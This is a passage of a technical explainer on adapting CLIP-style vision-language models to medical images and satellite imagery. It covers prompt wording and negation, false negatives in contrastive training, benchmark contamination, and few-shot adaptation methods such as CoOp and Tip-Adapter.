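The images' ranking, and therefore the AUC, depends only on the direction of y₁ − y₀, the difference between the two prompts' text vectors. For "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", that direction is determined by how the word "no" changes the text vector, which may have little to do with what pneumonia looks like.

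Small changes in wording can reverse the ranking. When Restrepo and colleagues switched to a pair of phrases, one using "with" and the other "without", MedSigLIP's AUC fell from 0.582 to 0.373. An AUC that far below 0.5 means healthy eyes usually got a higher disease score than diseased ones. Swapping the two phrases would have given 0.627, better than the original wording. FLAIR, one of the eye models, improved from 0.720 to 0.822 when the prompts stated specific findings.

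Near-synonyms also give different results. *Investigating Zero-Shot Diagnostic Pathology in Vision-Language Models with Efficient Prompt Design* (2025) compared "dysplasia", "atypia" and "precancerous" as names for the same changes in tissue. The AUC depended on the word, and the best word differed between models, so a user without labelled images has no reliable way to choose one.

General CLIP models handle negation badly. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), none scored above 39% on questions with four possible answers, and SigLIP did no better than the original CLIP. Training on medical data does not remove the problem. *NAST* (2026) tested seven medical models, including BiomedCLIP, on affirmative and negated questions with the same structure and clinical meaning, and all seven did worse on the negated ones.

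This is surprising at first, because radiology reports are full of phrases like "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs). *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) points out that a finding and its negation share most of their words, which can give them similar text vectors. Contrastive pretraining on reports may also contribute, because it treats "no pleural effusion" as a wrong description of nearly every healthy patient in the batch.

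### Where the image-text pairs come from

Scientific articles are the largest public source of captioned medical images. Lozano and colleagues downloaded 6 million articles from PubMed Central, an open archive, and used the links in each article's file to match images with captions. This produced 24 million pairs, but 57% of the images are plots and charts, and only 17% are microscope or clinical images. Training on all the pairs gave an average accuracy of 41.4%, hardly better than OpenCLIP without any medical training. Accuracy was 47.7% when they removed charts, tables and similar figures and trained on the remaining 6 million pairs.

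Hospitals already have images paired with specialists' reports. A chest X-ray report usually has a detailed "findings" part and a short "impression", and developers train on the whole report, the impression or single sentences. CT scans are harder to match with text because one report covers a whole stack of slices. For MedSigLIP, Google chose slices that the report linked to an abnormality. *Large-scale and Fine-grained Vision-language Pre-training for Enhanced CT Image Understanding* (2025) instead matches each organ with the part of the report about it.

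### When another patient's report is also true

Two patients with healthy lungs may have almost the same report. If both are in the same batch, the contrastive loss still pushes each patient's image away from the other's report, even though that report also fits the image. Researchers call such an image-report pair a false negative.

Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, counted false negatives in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports. In a batch of 128, "No lung opacity" was also true of, on average, 85 of the other 127 images. "Lung opacity" was true of 14 others, and even the rare finding "fracture" was true of 2.

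These numbers limit how low the loss can go for a model that uses only medical content. If a sentence fits m images in the batch, such a model gives all m the same score. The sentence's own image then gets a probability of at most 1/m, so the loss is at least log m. For "No lung opacity", m is about 86 and the minimum loss is 4.45, while random guessing among 128 images gives 4.85. To get below the minimum, the model must use something other than the finding, such as a marker on the X-ray or a habit of phrasing.

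When Gao and colleagues trained on whole reports, the zero-shot AUC rose to 0.661 and then fell to 0.601, while the training loss kept falling. They also checked whether the part of the X-ray most similar to a phrase about an enlarged heart was in the right place. This was true in 39.4% of cases when the AUC peaked, but in only 21.3% at the end of training.

Larger batches made matters worse, and with 1,024 pairs the models learned almost nothing. Gao and colleagues explain this by splitting the training signal at the start, when all B images in the batch have equal scores. One part raises the scores of all m matching images. The other raises the sentence's own image above the other matches. The ratio of their squared lengths is

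$$\frac{\|\text{own image above other matches}\|^2}{\|\text{all matches above the rest}\|^2}=\frac{1-1/m}{1/m-1/B}=\frac{B(m-1)}{B-m}$$

For "No lung opacity", the larger part is about 260 times the smaller in a batch of 128 and 2,100 times in a batch of 1,024. The model learns what the sentence means only from the smaller part. Training could still succeed, because the larger part may partly cancel out across many pairs.

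Gao and colleagues also tested whether the grey images or the medical jargon could be responsible instead. They generated pictures that always show two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder, with "reports" that listed the objects' colours, sizes and materials in place of medical findings. Training failed in the same two ways, so repetitive reports are enough to cause both problems.

Their remedy is to change which texts count as correct. Software reads each report and lists the findings as present or absent. A sentence then counts as correct for every image whose list agrees with it. If Mᵢ is the set of mᵢ sentences that fit image i, and pᵢⱼ is the share that sentence j gets, the loss for choosing among the sentences is

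$$L_i=-\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j\in M_i}\log p_{ij}$$

With 60,000 training pairs, this raised the best AUC on MIMIC-CXR from 0.682 to 0.816, and it barely fell afterwards. The 0.816 is inflated because the test labels follow the same scheme as the list of findings used in training. With a different list, the AUC was 0.758. The gains on two outside collections were smaller but still clear, from 0.821 to 0.866 on CheXpert and from 0.831 to 0.873 on VinDr. Some of the improvement may come simply from the extra labels that the software extracts.

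Training on single sentences also helps. With corrected targets, it worked in batches of up to 2,048, but training on whole reports or impressions still failed at 1,024. On CT scans, switching from reports to sentences raised the AUC from 0.679 to 0.758, and correcting the targets then raised it to 0.793.

Other methods change the loss in different ways:

- *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (2025) gives other patients' reports partial credit according to their similarity. When Gao and colleagues retrained this method on their own data, it scored 0.835 on CheXpert.
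- *SCCL-DT* (2026) leaves suspected false negatives out of the loss without counting them as correct.
- *SentZero* (2026) keeps the usual loss and adds a term that draws the most relevant image patches towards matching sentences from other patients.
- The organ-by-organ CT method trains two models, each of which corrects the other's targets. It needs this because most organs are normal, which makes false negatives even more common.

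### Chest X-rays: CheXzero

CheXzero was trained with CLIP's loss on chest X-rays and their reports. In *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) found its accuracy comparable to that of radiologists. On an outside dataset, CheXzero beat a fully supervised model on three of eight conditions, even though it was trained without labels for them.

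CheXzero's accuracy may depend heavily on the test set-up. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) tested it on five CheXpert findings, with the same image preparation for every model. Its average AUC was only 0.56, and a similar model, CXR-CLIP, scored 0.58. The study reports these numbers only as context. Gao and colleagues' own models, trained with CheXzero's type of objective, reached about 0.79 on 14 CheXpert labels, so the weak result probably reflects the set-up more than the training method.

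Newer X-ray models do transfer to other hospitals. *RadPRISM* (2026) tested a model on X-rays from Stanford, which supplied none of its training data. The model's AUC averaged 0.861 and ranged from 0.767 for fractures to 0.973 for a collapsed lung. The model in *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026) reached an AUC of 0.974 on the Shenzhen collection and 0.913 on TBX11K, without training on the diseases it was tested on.

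### Tissue slides: CONCH

CONCH was trained on 1.17 million pairs of tissue images and captions from PubMed articles and educational material. It did best in the comparison of words for precancerous tissue. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* found that classifiers trained on CONCH's image features did about as well as those built on Virchow2, an image-only model trained on 3.1 million whole slides.

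CONCH's zero-shot results are less consistent. *From Algorithms to Assets*, a review, reports that CONCH performs poorly on rare diseases and on tasks with many classes, and notes that its training and test data may overlap. Specialist training doesn't guarantee good results on easier tasks either. PLIP, another pathology model, did rather poorly on PatchCamelyon in the tests reported in *BiomedCLIP*.

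Differences between hospitals are a particular problem for tissue images, because laboratories use different stains and scanners. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public pathology models. The models' features predicted an image's hospital more accurately than its tissue or cancer type. Classifiers built on these features tended to confuse a cancer with other types from the same hospital. If most examples of one cancer come from a single hospital, such a classifier could score well by recognising that hospital's stain.

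The problem has persisted. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a test of 20 models, on data from 34 medical centres, that found the same sensitivity. Its remedy is to fine-tune a model on images of the same piece of tissue under different stains and scanners, so that the images' vectors become more alike.

### A broad model: MedSigLIP

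Google made MedSigLIP by training SigLIP further on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs. About 32.6 million use tiles from microscope slides of tissue, and the other 635,000 use X-rays, CT and MRI slices, and images of skin and retinas. Medical data made up only 2% of the training mix. The rest was SigLIP's original web data, which Google kept to preserve the model's general abilities.

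In Google's tests, the average zero-shot AUC was 0.870 on eight tissue tasks, close to a linear probe's 0.878. On 79 skin conditions, the zero-shot AUC was 0.851. The report does not give scores for the original SigLIP, so the tests do not show how much the medical training improved the results.

MedSigLIP does less well on data from sources it was not trained on. Its zero-shot AUC was 0.759 in Google's test on retinal images from EyePACS, which also supplied 199,258 of its training images. The AUC was 0.582 in Restrepo and colleagues' test, which used other collections. The tasks differ, but Restrepo and colleagues' test required only a yes-or-no answer, which should not be harder than the grading in Google's test.

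On skin images, *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) measured how often the right diagnosis had the highest score:

| Collection | MedSigLIP | BiomedCLIP | DermLIP (skin only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 24.2% | 24.6% | 24.0% |
| eSkinHealth | 26.5% | 28.2% | 29.3% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 28.4% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 55.4% | 46.4% | 53.1% |

A model with these accuracies can still have a high AUC, because the correct diagnosis can rank above most others without coming first. PAD-UFES-20 has only six classes, and 2,047 of its images were in MedSigLIP's training data.

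Other broad models are just as uneven. In *MedP-CLIP* (2026), BiomedCLIP scored 48% on knee scans and 56% on retinal photographs, both two-class tasks. The best model in *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision-Language Learning* (2026) averaged 0.674 over 11 zero-shot tests, against 0.594 for the strongest earlier model. The new model came first on ten tests, but on pneumonia it scored 0.722 and another model scored 0.911. Every model scored poorly on PanNuke, which has 19 tissue classes.

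## Satellite and aerial images

Web collections contain very few overhead images. Wang, Prabha and colleagues (*SkyScript*, 2023) used a classifier to search LAION-2B for them and found 726,000, or 0.03% of the collection. Space agencies and companies keep most satellite images in their own archives, usually without captions, because satellites take them automatically and nobody has a reason to describe each one. Since linear probes already classify land well from CLIP's image vectors, the harder problem is teaching a model which words go with overhead images.

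### How a view from above differs

An overhead image has no natural top, unlike a street photograph, which has the sky at the top. Turning it by 90 degrees gives an equally valid picture, so "left of" means little unless someone fixes the orientation. In *RemoteCLIP*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a satellite version of CLIP on images turned by random multiples of 90 degrees. In a smaller test, this raised the average score for matching images with captions from 37.7% to 38.9%, but the zero-shot classification score stayed at 48%.

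Scale also varies far more in satellite and aerial images than in ordinary photographs. *SATIN* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2023) gathers datasets in which one pixel covers anything from 6 centimetres to 1 kilometre of ground. An image 256 pixels wide can therefore show an area 15 metres or 256 kilometres across. A car is about 15 pixels long at 30 centimetres per pixel, roughly the width of one patch in ViT-L/14, but smaller than a pixel at 10 metres per pixel.

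Many satellites also record light that people cannot see. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites measure 13 bands, including near-infrared, which healthy plants reflect strongly. CLIP's image encoder accepts only red, green and blue.

### EuroSAT and its class names

EuroSAT contains 27,000 Sentinel-2 tiles from Europe, each 64 pixels wide. At 10 metres per pixel, a tile is 640 metres across. CLIP enlarges it to 224 pixels, so each patch in ViT-L/14 covers a square of ground 40 metres across. The enlargement adds no detail, and a house still covers about one original pixel.

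Some of the ten class names, such as "forest" and "river", describe what the tile shows, but "annual crop", "permanent crop" and "pasture" describe how farmers use the land. Permanent crops include orchards and vineyards, which can look like other green and brown land at this resolution. OpenAI replaced "herbaceous vegetation" with "brushland or shrubland", which is plainer English but strictly means woody plants rather than grasses and herbs.

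The best prompt wording also depends on the model. In *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Foundation Models without Annotations via Ground Remote Alignment*, Mall, Phoo and colleagues (2023) used photographs taken on the ground to help train a model called GRAFT. GRAFT did better with the prompt "a photo of a {}", while CLIP did better with prompts that mention a satellite.

Three teams have published EuroSAT scores for some of the same models:

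| Model | Liu and colleagues | Mall and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.1% | 47.6% | – |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 60.2% | – | 41.9% |
| RemoteCLIP ViT-B/32 | 36.0% | 38.6% | 30.7% |
| RemoteCLIP ViT-L/14 | 59.9% | – | 27.8% |

The scores for ViT-L/14 differ by 18 points for CLIP and 32 for RemoteCLIP. Wang and colleagues used 2,700 test images, so sampling error explains only about 2 points. Wording is a likely cause, especially since the two CLIP scores differ by only 2.5 points on RESISC45, where most classes are everyday nouns. But the teams may also have prepared the images differently. Mall and colleagues tried either enlarging the small tiles or surrounding them with a border, and found that CLIP worked best with enlarged tiles and the larger GRAFT model with bordered ones. These comparisons therefore give only an upper bound on the effect of wording.

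SkyCLIP, the model that Wang and colleagues trained, scores much higher when it is tested without text. *FLAVARS* (2025) classified each image using the five labelled images with the most similar SkyCLIP vectors. This method scored 94.9% on EuroSAT and 91.0% on RESISC45, compared with 51.3% and 70.9% in Wang and colleagues' zero-shot tests. The two papers may have used different versions of SkyCLIP, but the gap of more than 40 points on EuroSAT still suggests that, even after specialist training, text prompts often fail to retrieve information that the image vectors contain.

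### SATIN: 27 datasets in one test

Roberts and colleagues built the SATIN benchmark in 2023 because earlier evaluations of CLIP-style models covered only a few satellite datasets. The benchmark combines 27 datasets with more than 250 classes. The overall score is the geometric mean of the 27 accuracies, so a very low score on one dataset lowers it sharply. The best general model, OpenCLIP's ViT-G/14, scored 52.0%.

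The table shows the results for the six groups of tasks, in per cent. The guessing rates are also geometric means, calculated as if all classes were equally common. The table omits them for two groups in which an image can have several labels.

| Group | Datasets | Guessing | CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover, such as forest or water | 3 | 16 | 53 | 52 |
| Land use, such as a church or car park | 11 | 5 | 59 | 63 |
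| Land use at several levels of detail | 2 | – | 51 | 50 |
| Scenes with several labels | 4 | – | 48 | 50 |
| Rare subjects, such as hurricane damage | 5 | 29 | 44 | 44 |
| False-colour images | 2 | 35 | 35 | 31 |

Both models did worst on false-colour images, which display near-infrared light as red, red as green and green as blue. They scored no better than guessing on these images, while DeCLIP and ALBEF, which were trained on less data, scored 58% and 51%. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the larger models had adapted too closely to natural photographs.

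The hardest dataset tests whether a model can identify which of ten Canadian crops an image shows. People also find these crops hard to tell apart by eye, although networks trained on labelled images do far better than guessing.

Fine-tuning a CLIP ViT-B/32 on only about 13,000 captioned overhead images raised its score by 9.9 points, putting it ahead of every larger model in the study. According to Roberts and colleagues, only one of SATIN's 27 datasets shared images with the fine-tuning data.

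### Making captions for images that have none

Liu and colleagues made captions from existing labels. Ten datasets had boxes around objects such as ships and tennis courts, and four had outlines, which software converted to boxes. Fixed rules then produced five captions per image. One describes the objects at the centre and another describes those elsewhere. Rotating an image can change which objects are on the left or right, but not which are at the centre. The other three captions state how many objects of each kind there are, using "many" or a similar phrase for more than ten. Together with three existing caption collections, these captions gave 828,725 image-caption pairs.

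These captions contain the counts that web captions leave out. On a test with one to ten objects per image, RemoteCLIP was clearly better at counting than CLIP. Most of the test images came from DOTA, a collection that also supplied training images, but Liu and colleagues took the two sets from separate parts of it.

To train GeoRSCLIP, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues filtered web data (*RS5M and GeoRSCLIP*, 2023). They started with 4.2 billion image-caption pairs from 11 public collections and used a keyword search to reduce these to 6.1 million. Removing duplicates and pictures that did not look like overhead images left 3.0 million. They added 2.1 million images from three satellite datasets and had a model write the captions. *LHRS-Bot* (2024) criticises the resulting dataset for its lack of orthorectified satellite images, which software has corrected so that every point appears as if seen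 from directly above.

Maps are another source of text. Wang and colleagues matched satellite and aerial images with OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, and turned its tags into captions. One classifier predicted whether a tag described something visible from above, and another estimated the resolution needed to see it. The second chose correctly among five options only 53% of the time. The team then used CLIP to discard the worst-matching half of the pairs, leaving 2.6 million. In a sample of 1,000, 96.1% of the tags were correct. The captions can still contain details that no image shows, such as the voltage of a power line.

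Mall and colleagues avoided captions altogether. They collected photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and found satellite or aerial images of the places where people had taken them. CLIP's encoder for ordinary photographs stayed frozen, while a second encoder learned to give each overhead image a vector close to those of its ground photographs. If sᵢ is the vector of overhead image i and gᵢⱼ that of the j-th of its nᵢ photographs, the loss for a batch of N overhead images is

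$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\log\frac{e^{s_i\cdot g_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{a=1}^{N}\sum_{b=1}^{n_a}e^{s_i\cdot g_{ab}/\tau}}$$

CLIP has already learned to match photographs of lakes with the word "lake", so moving an overhead image's embedding closer to those of the photographs also moves it closer to that of the word. A model trained directly on the photographs' captions, some of which were just file names, scored 65.4% on a validation set, compared with 74.8% for one trained to match the photographs.

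This approach works poorly for things that move. A ship in a photograph has usually left before the satellite passes, so a search for "cargo ship" mostly returns places where ships might be. Mall and colleagues also warn that the frozen text encoder may encode phrases like "left of" from the viewpoint of someone on the ground.

### How much the extra training gains

Each row compares a satellite model with general CLIP as tested by the same team:

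| Model | Source of the text | Training pairs | EuroSAT, CLIP → new model | RESISC45, CLIP → new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RemoteCLIP ViT-L/14 | Boxes, outlines and existing captions | 0.8 million | 60.2% → 59.9% | 69.2% → 79.8% |
| SkyCLIP ViT-L/14 | Map tags | 2.6 million | 41.9% → 51.3% | 66.7% → 70.9% |
| GRAFT ViT-B/16 | Ground photographs | 8.7 million | 53.6% → 63.8% | – |

GeoRSCLIP's ViT-B/32 scored 61.4% on EuroSAT and 72.7% on RESISC45. Its largest version, a ViT-H/14, reached 67.5% and 73.8%.

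RemoteCLIP did not improve on CLIP's EuroSAT scores, and its smaller models did much worse than the CLIP models they started from. Image resolution may be the reason. Liu and colleagues trained RemoteCLIP on high-resolution images and suspect that EuroSAT's coarse tiles are too different. GeoRSCLIP's training data included BigEarthNet, which consists of Sentinel-2 images like EuroSAT's, and its EuroSAT scores are among the highest.

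GRAFT's gain depended on the encoder. With ViT-B/32, EuroSAT accuracy rose only from 47.6% to 47.8%. On SAT-6, a set of tiny aerial images with six kinds of land cover, accuracy with the same size of encoder rose from 30.4% to 72.4%.

To find out how much the map captions contributed, Wang and colleagues trained the same CLIP model on the 726,000 overhead images from LAION-2B with their original web captions. Average accuracy on seven datasets rose from 53.8% to 57.9%, compared with 59.9% for the map data. Ordinary web pairs, once filtered for overhead images, therefore gave about two thirds of the gain. On EuroSAT, the web pairs did slightly better than the map data.

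The model also outperformed CLIP on classes it had not seen in the map data. After the researchers removed ten classes from that data, including cemeteries and wind turbines, its accuracy on those classes in the PatternNet dataset was 94.0%, compared with 86.5% for CLIP.

### Overlap between training and test images

Liu and colleagues tried to remove test images from RemoteCLIP's training data by comparing short fingerprints of the pictures. However, *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Multi-Retrieval* (Hachnochi, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) reports that RemoteCLIP's training data included images from AID, one of the 12 test datasets. RemoteCLIP's ViT-B/32 gained 25.7 points over CLIP on AID, more than on any other dataset. Without AID, its average gain falls from 6.4 to 4.6 points, and the ViT-L/14's average gain falls from 5.6 to 4.5.

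The choice of datasets matters even more. On Wang and colleagues' seven datasets, RemoteCLIP's ViT-L/14 averaged 50.0%, below the original CLIP's 53.8%.

Other models have similar problems. *A Survey on Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) lists RESISC45, AID and UC Merced, another set of aerial scenes, among the training data for RS-CLIP, but Hachnochi and colleagues include its scores on all three in their table of zero-shot results. GeoRSCLIP was trained on fMoW, BigEarthNet and Million-AID, so none of these can serve as an independent test of it. SkyCLIP is less affected because, although its training images may show some of the same places as the test sets, they usually come from different cameras.

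### The newest models

General models have caught up with most of the satellite models from 2023. In Hachnochi and colleagues' comparison, SigLIP 2 scores 72.4% on RESISC45, slightly above SkyCLIP and about level with GeoRSCLIP. On fMoW, which has about 60 kinds of building and land use, it scores 41.3%, compared with 28.0% for SkyCLIP.

Hachnochi and colleagues at Google trained SigLIP 2 further on more than 200 million overhead images. Google's Gemini model generated most of the captions, using landmarks from Google Maps. The team then added close-ups of about 40 kinds of object. The resulting model, RS-SigLIP2MR, scores 50.6% on fMoW and 80.4% on RESISC45. The RESISC45 score is almost 14 points below the 94.1% that a linear probe on CLIP reached in 2021. The team tested the model on five classification datasets but not on SATIN as a whole. GEOBench-VLM, a newer benchmark, is meant for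 generative vision-language models.

The researchers argue that such classification tests reward models for recognising the general type of scene. Analysts more often want every image that contains, say, a construction site beside water. Their own tests therefore rank all the images for each query, using a modified average precision. If k images are correct and the indicator I(r) is 1 when the image at rank r is one of them, the score is

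$$AP=\frac{\sum_{r}I(r)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}I(i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sqrt i}$$

A single correct image in fourth place scores 50%, compared with 25% under the usual formula. These are some of the results:

| Model | Local areas | One million US images | SkySpector |
|---|---|---|---|
| RemoteCLIP | 39.1% | 28.2% | 36.7% |
| GeoRSCLIP | 54.6% | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | 58.1% | 50.7% | 47.6% |
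| Perception Encoder | 61.9% | 54.3% | 53.2% |
| RS-SigLIP2, without the close-ups | 60.4% | 42.1% | 46.4% |
| RS-SigLIP2MR | 71.0% | 68.7% | 53.9% |

RS-SigLIP2, an earlier Google model trained on similar data, classifies scenes better than SigLIP 2, with 80.1% on RESISC45, but is worse at searching the million images. A model may learn little about small objects from captions for whole scenes. The close-ups probably account for much of the newer model's improvement, although Google also rewrote the captions and cleaned the data.

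Google's team built the first two tests as well as the winning model. On SkySpector, which another team built, the model leads the general-purpose Perception Encoder by only 0.7 points. The million-image test has incomplete labels because annotators checked only the top 30 results from each selected model.

Increasing the input size from 224 to 512 pixels for the same scenes raised scores on three tests by only about one point. When the larger images covered more ground instead, the score for finding mobile phone towers fell from 44.4% to 38.5%, perhaps because each tower took up less of the picture.

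### Using more than three bands

An encoder can accept more bands if developers widen its first layer. In ViT-B/16, that layer normally receives 768 numbers per patch (16 × 16 pixels in three colours). Mall and colleagues widened it to 3,072 numbers for 12 Sentinel-2 bands. They copied CLIP's weights for red, green and blue and set the weights for the other bands to zero, so the new bands had no effect on the encoder's output until training changed those weights.

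After training on 100,000 pairs, this version scored 53.8% on EuroSAT, compared with 52.5% for a three-colour version trained on the same images. With about 5,400 test images, each score has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so the gain could be due to chance. More training data might produce a larger gain.

*Beyond the Visible* (2025) extends the idea with a multispectral model built on a CLIP model pretrained on LAION-2B. Its zero-shot tests use Sentinel-2 images from EuroSAT, BigEarthNet and METER-ML. BigEarthNet's images can have several labels, so the test compares an image's similarity to each class with its average similarity to all the others. If such a model beats ordinary CLIP, the gain could come from the extra bands or from its training on many more Sentinel-2 images. Comparing versions with and without the extra bands, as Mall and colleagues did, separates the two effects.

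The largest satellite models still rely mainly on visible light. Wang and colleagues used only the red, green and blue bands, even where other bands were available. As of November 2026, Hachnochi and colleagues list multispectral and radar images as future work.

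## Adapting CLIP with its weights frozen

CLIP's vectors for satellite images contain much more information about land use than CLIP recovers by matching them to text descriptions. Few-shot adaptation tries to close such gaps using a few labelled images per class, usually 1 to 16. Many methods do this without changing either encoder.

Zero-shot classification gives class k the score t x · yₖ, where x is the image vector, yₖ is the text vector for the class, and t is a scaling constant. Learned prompts change yₖ, cache methods add a term to the score based on labelled examples, and some probes combine yₖ with a vector learned from labels. These methods all leave x unchanged, so they can help only if x already contains the information the task needs. Visual prompts do change x, because they alter the image before it reaches the encoder.

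### Learned prompts

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, replaced the words around a class name with learned vectors. Their method is called CoOp, for Context Optimization. If v₁ to v_M are the learned vectors, cₖ stands for the word vectors of the class name and g is the text encoder, then

$$y_k=g(v_1,\dots,v_M,c_k)$$

Training adjusts the vectors v₁, …, v_M to raise the probability of the right class for each labelled image. With 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, CoOp learns 8,192 numbers and uses the same ones for every class.

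CoOp's gains vary widely between datasets. With a ResNet-50 and 16 examples per class, it beat handwritten prompts by more than 45 percentage points on EuroSAT, more than 20 on the texture dataset DTD and 4.8 on ImageNet. It gained little on pet breeds and lost accuracy on Food101, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to wrong labels and odd colours in the training images. On EuroSAT, a linear probe trained on the same examples did about as well as CoOp, so most of the gain on that dataset seems to come from the labels and little from the text encoder.

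Despite CoOp's success, users cannot learn what prompts to write from its learned vectors. The vocabulary entries closest to those vectors included a few relevant ones, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for pets, but the sequences made no sense as prompts.

A second version of CoOp learns separate vectors for each class, which comes to 81,920 numbers for EuroSAT's ten classes. It beat the shared version on EuroSAT with 16 examples per class, but across the datasets it mostly did worse with fewer than eight. *LiteEmbed* (2026) learns one vector per class, which replaces the class name. This suits rare classes whose names CLIP represents poorly, such as the dish anarsa.

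### Accuracy on unseen classes

CoOp's training loss covers only the classes with labelled images, so the learned vectors can make the prompts worse for other classes. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, measured this effect by training on half of each dataset's classes, with 16 examples per class, and testing a ViT-B/16 on both halves.

They also proposed a remedy called CoCoOp, in which the prompt depends on the image. A small network h turns the image vector into a correction that CoCoOp adds to every learned vector:

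$$v_m(x)=v_m+h(x)$$

These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | Seen: CLIP | Seen: CoOp | Seen: CoCoOp | Unseen: CLIP | Unseen: CoOp | Unseen: CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 56.5 | 92.2 | 87.5 | 64.1 | 54.7 | 60.0 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.2 | 79.4 | 77.0 | 59.9 | 41.2 | 56.0 |
| Aircraft models | 27.2 | 40.4 | 33.4 | 36.3 | 22.3 | 23.7 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 69.4 | 80.6 | 79.7 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 76.9 |
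| Pet breeds | 91.2 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 97.3 | 95.3 | 97.7 |

On EuroSAT, CoOp gained 36 points on the seen classes and lost 9 on the unseen ones. CoCoOp recovered about half of that loss but still did worse than the original CLIP on the unseen classes. The comparison somewhat favours CLIP, because its developers tuned the handwritten prompts using all the classes. CoCoOp is slow to train, since the text encoder has to process every class again for each image.

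CoCoOp's dependence on the image probably does not explain why it generalises better. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaced the image vector fed into h with fixed random noise, and accuracy improved on both seen and unseen classes.

CoOp still loses accuracy on unseen classes with newer encoders, but researchers have found ways to avoid this. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues repeated the test on 11 datasets with the base-size Perception Encoder in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Average accuracy on unseen classes was 85.8% with handwritten prompts and 81.3% with CoOp. KgCoOp, which penalises learned prompts for moving away from handwritten ones, scored 86.8%.

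Probes and cache methods learn nothing about a class without labelled images. For such classes, a user can still use the original text vectors and keep CLIP's zero-shot accuracy.

### Votes from labelled examples

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, add the labelled examples to the classifier without any training. The software stores the vector xᵢ of each labelled image along with its class. A new image then gets votes from the stored ones, with more weight for those that resemble it:

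$$s_k=t\,x\cdot y_k+\alpha\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{class }k}e^{-\beta(1-x\cdot x_i)}$$

α controls the weight given to the votes, and β controls how quickly an example's vote shrinks as its similarity falls. On ImageNet, α = 1 and β = 5.5 worked best.

Take the earlier picture of a road, which the zero-shot classifier mistook for a river. Suppose there are two labelled images per class, with these invented similarities to the new picture:

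| Class | Text score | Similarity to the two examples | Votes | Total with α = 1 | Total with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 22 | 0.75 and 0.70 | 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44 | 22.44 | 22.89 |
| River | 27 | 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.44 + 0.33 = 0.77 | 27.77 | 28.54 |
| Road | 26 | 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.76 + 0.58 = 1.34 | 27.34 | 28.67 |

With α = 1, the votes narrow the gap, but the answer is still "river". With α = 2, the answer changes to "road", with a probability of 53%. Doubling the number of examples at the same similarities would have the same effect as doubling α, so the best α depends on the number of examples as well as the dataset.

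With a ResNet-50 and 16 examples per class, Tip-Adapter gained 33.0 points on EuroSAT but only 1.7 on ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 60.3% to 62.0%. Weighting the votes too heavily (α = 4) lowered ImageNet accuracy to 59.1%, below the zero-shot score. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the stored vectors, which raised ImageNet accuracy to 65.5%.

### Settings chosen with extra labels

Many published few-shot results relied on far more labels than "few-shot" suggests, because settings like α and β were chosen using additional labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, point out that the original Tip-Adapter searched for α and β on the test set. Other methods use separate validation images. CoOp's split of EuroSAT, which later studies adopted, has 5,400 labelled validation images, 34 times as many as the 160 training images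 in a test with 16 per class.

In *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2024) applied the best settings for one dataset to another and found that the best settings depended heavily on the dataset. Earlier methods beat a linear probe that started from the text vectors only when the researchers tuned those methods on the target task.

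The effect is largest when labels are scarcest. Li and colleagues tested GDA, a method that models each class's image vectors as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and adds the resulting scores to the text scores. With two examples per class, its average accuracy was 70.2% when they tuned its weighting on held-out labels and 57.8% with a fixed weighting. Leave-one-out selection, which classifies each labelled image using the others and keeps the setting that gets the most right, reached 64.6% without extra labels. With 16 examples per class, it came within half a point of the tuned version.

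Software errors can matter as much as tuning. Bensaid and colleagues found that loading OpenAI's ViT-B/16 into OpenCLIP's default configuration silently replaces one of the network's functions with a similar one, lowering zero-shot accuracy by up to 16 points. Such errors could explain why some published scores for the same model differ.

### Probes that start from text

Huang, Shakeri and colleagues (2024), in *LP++*, combine text and labels in a linear probe. The score for class k is

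$$s_k=x\cdot(w_k+\alpha_k\,y_k)$$

The vector wₖ starts from the average of the labelled images, and training adjusts it together with αₖ, the weight of the class description. Each class has its own αₖ, so the text can have a large weight for "river" and a small one for "permanent crop". The method calculates its learning rates from the data, so they don't have to be tuned on validation images as they are in other methods.

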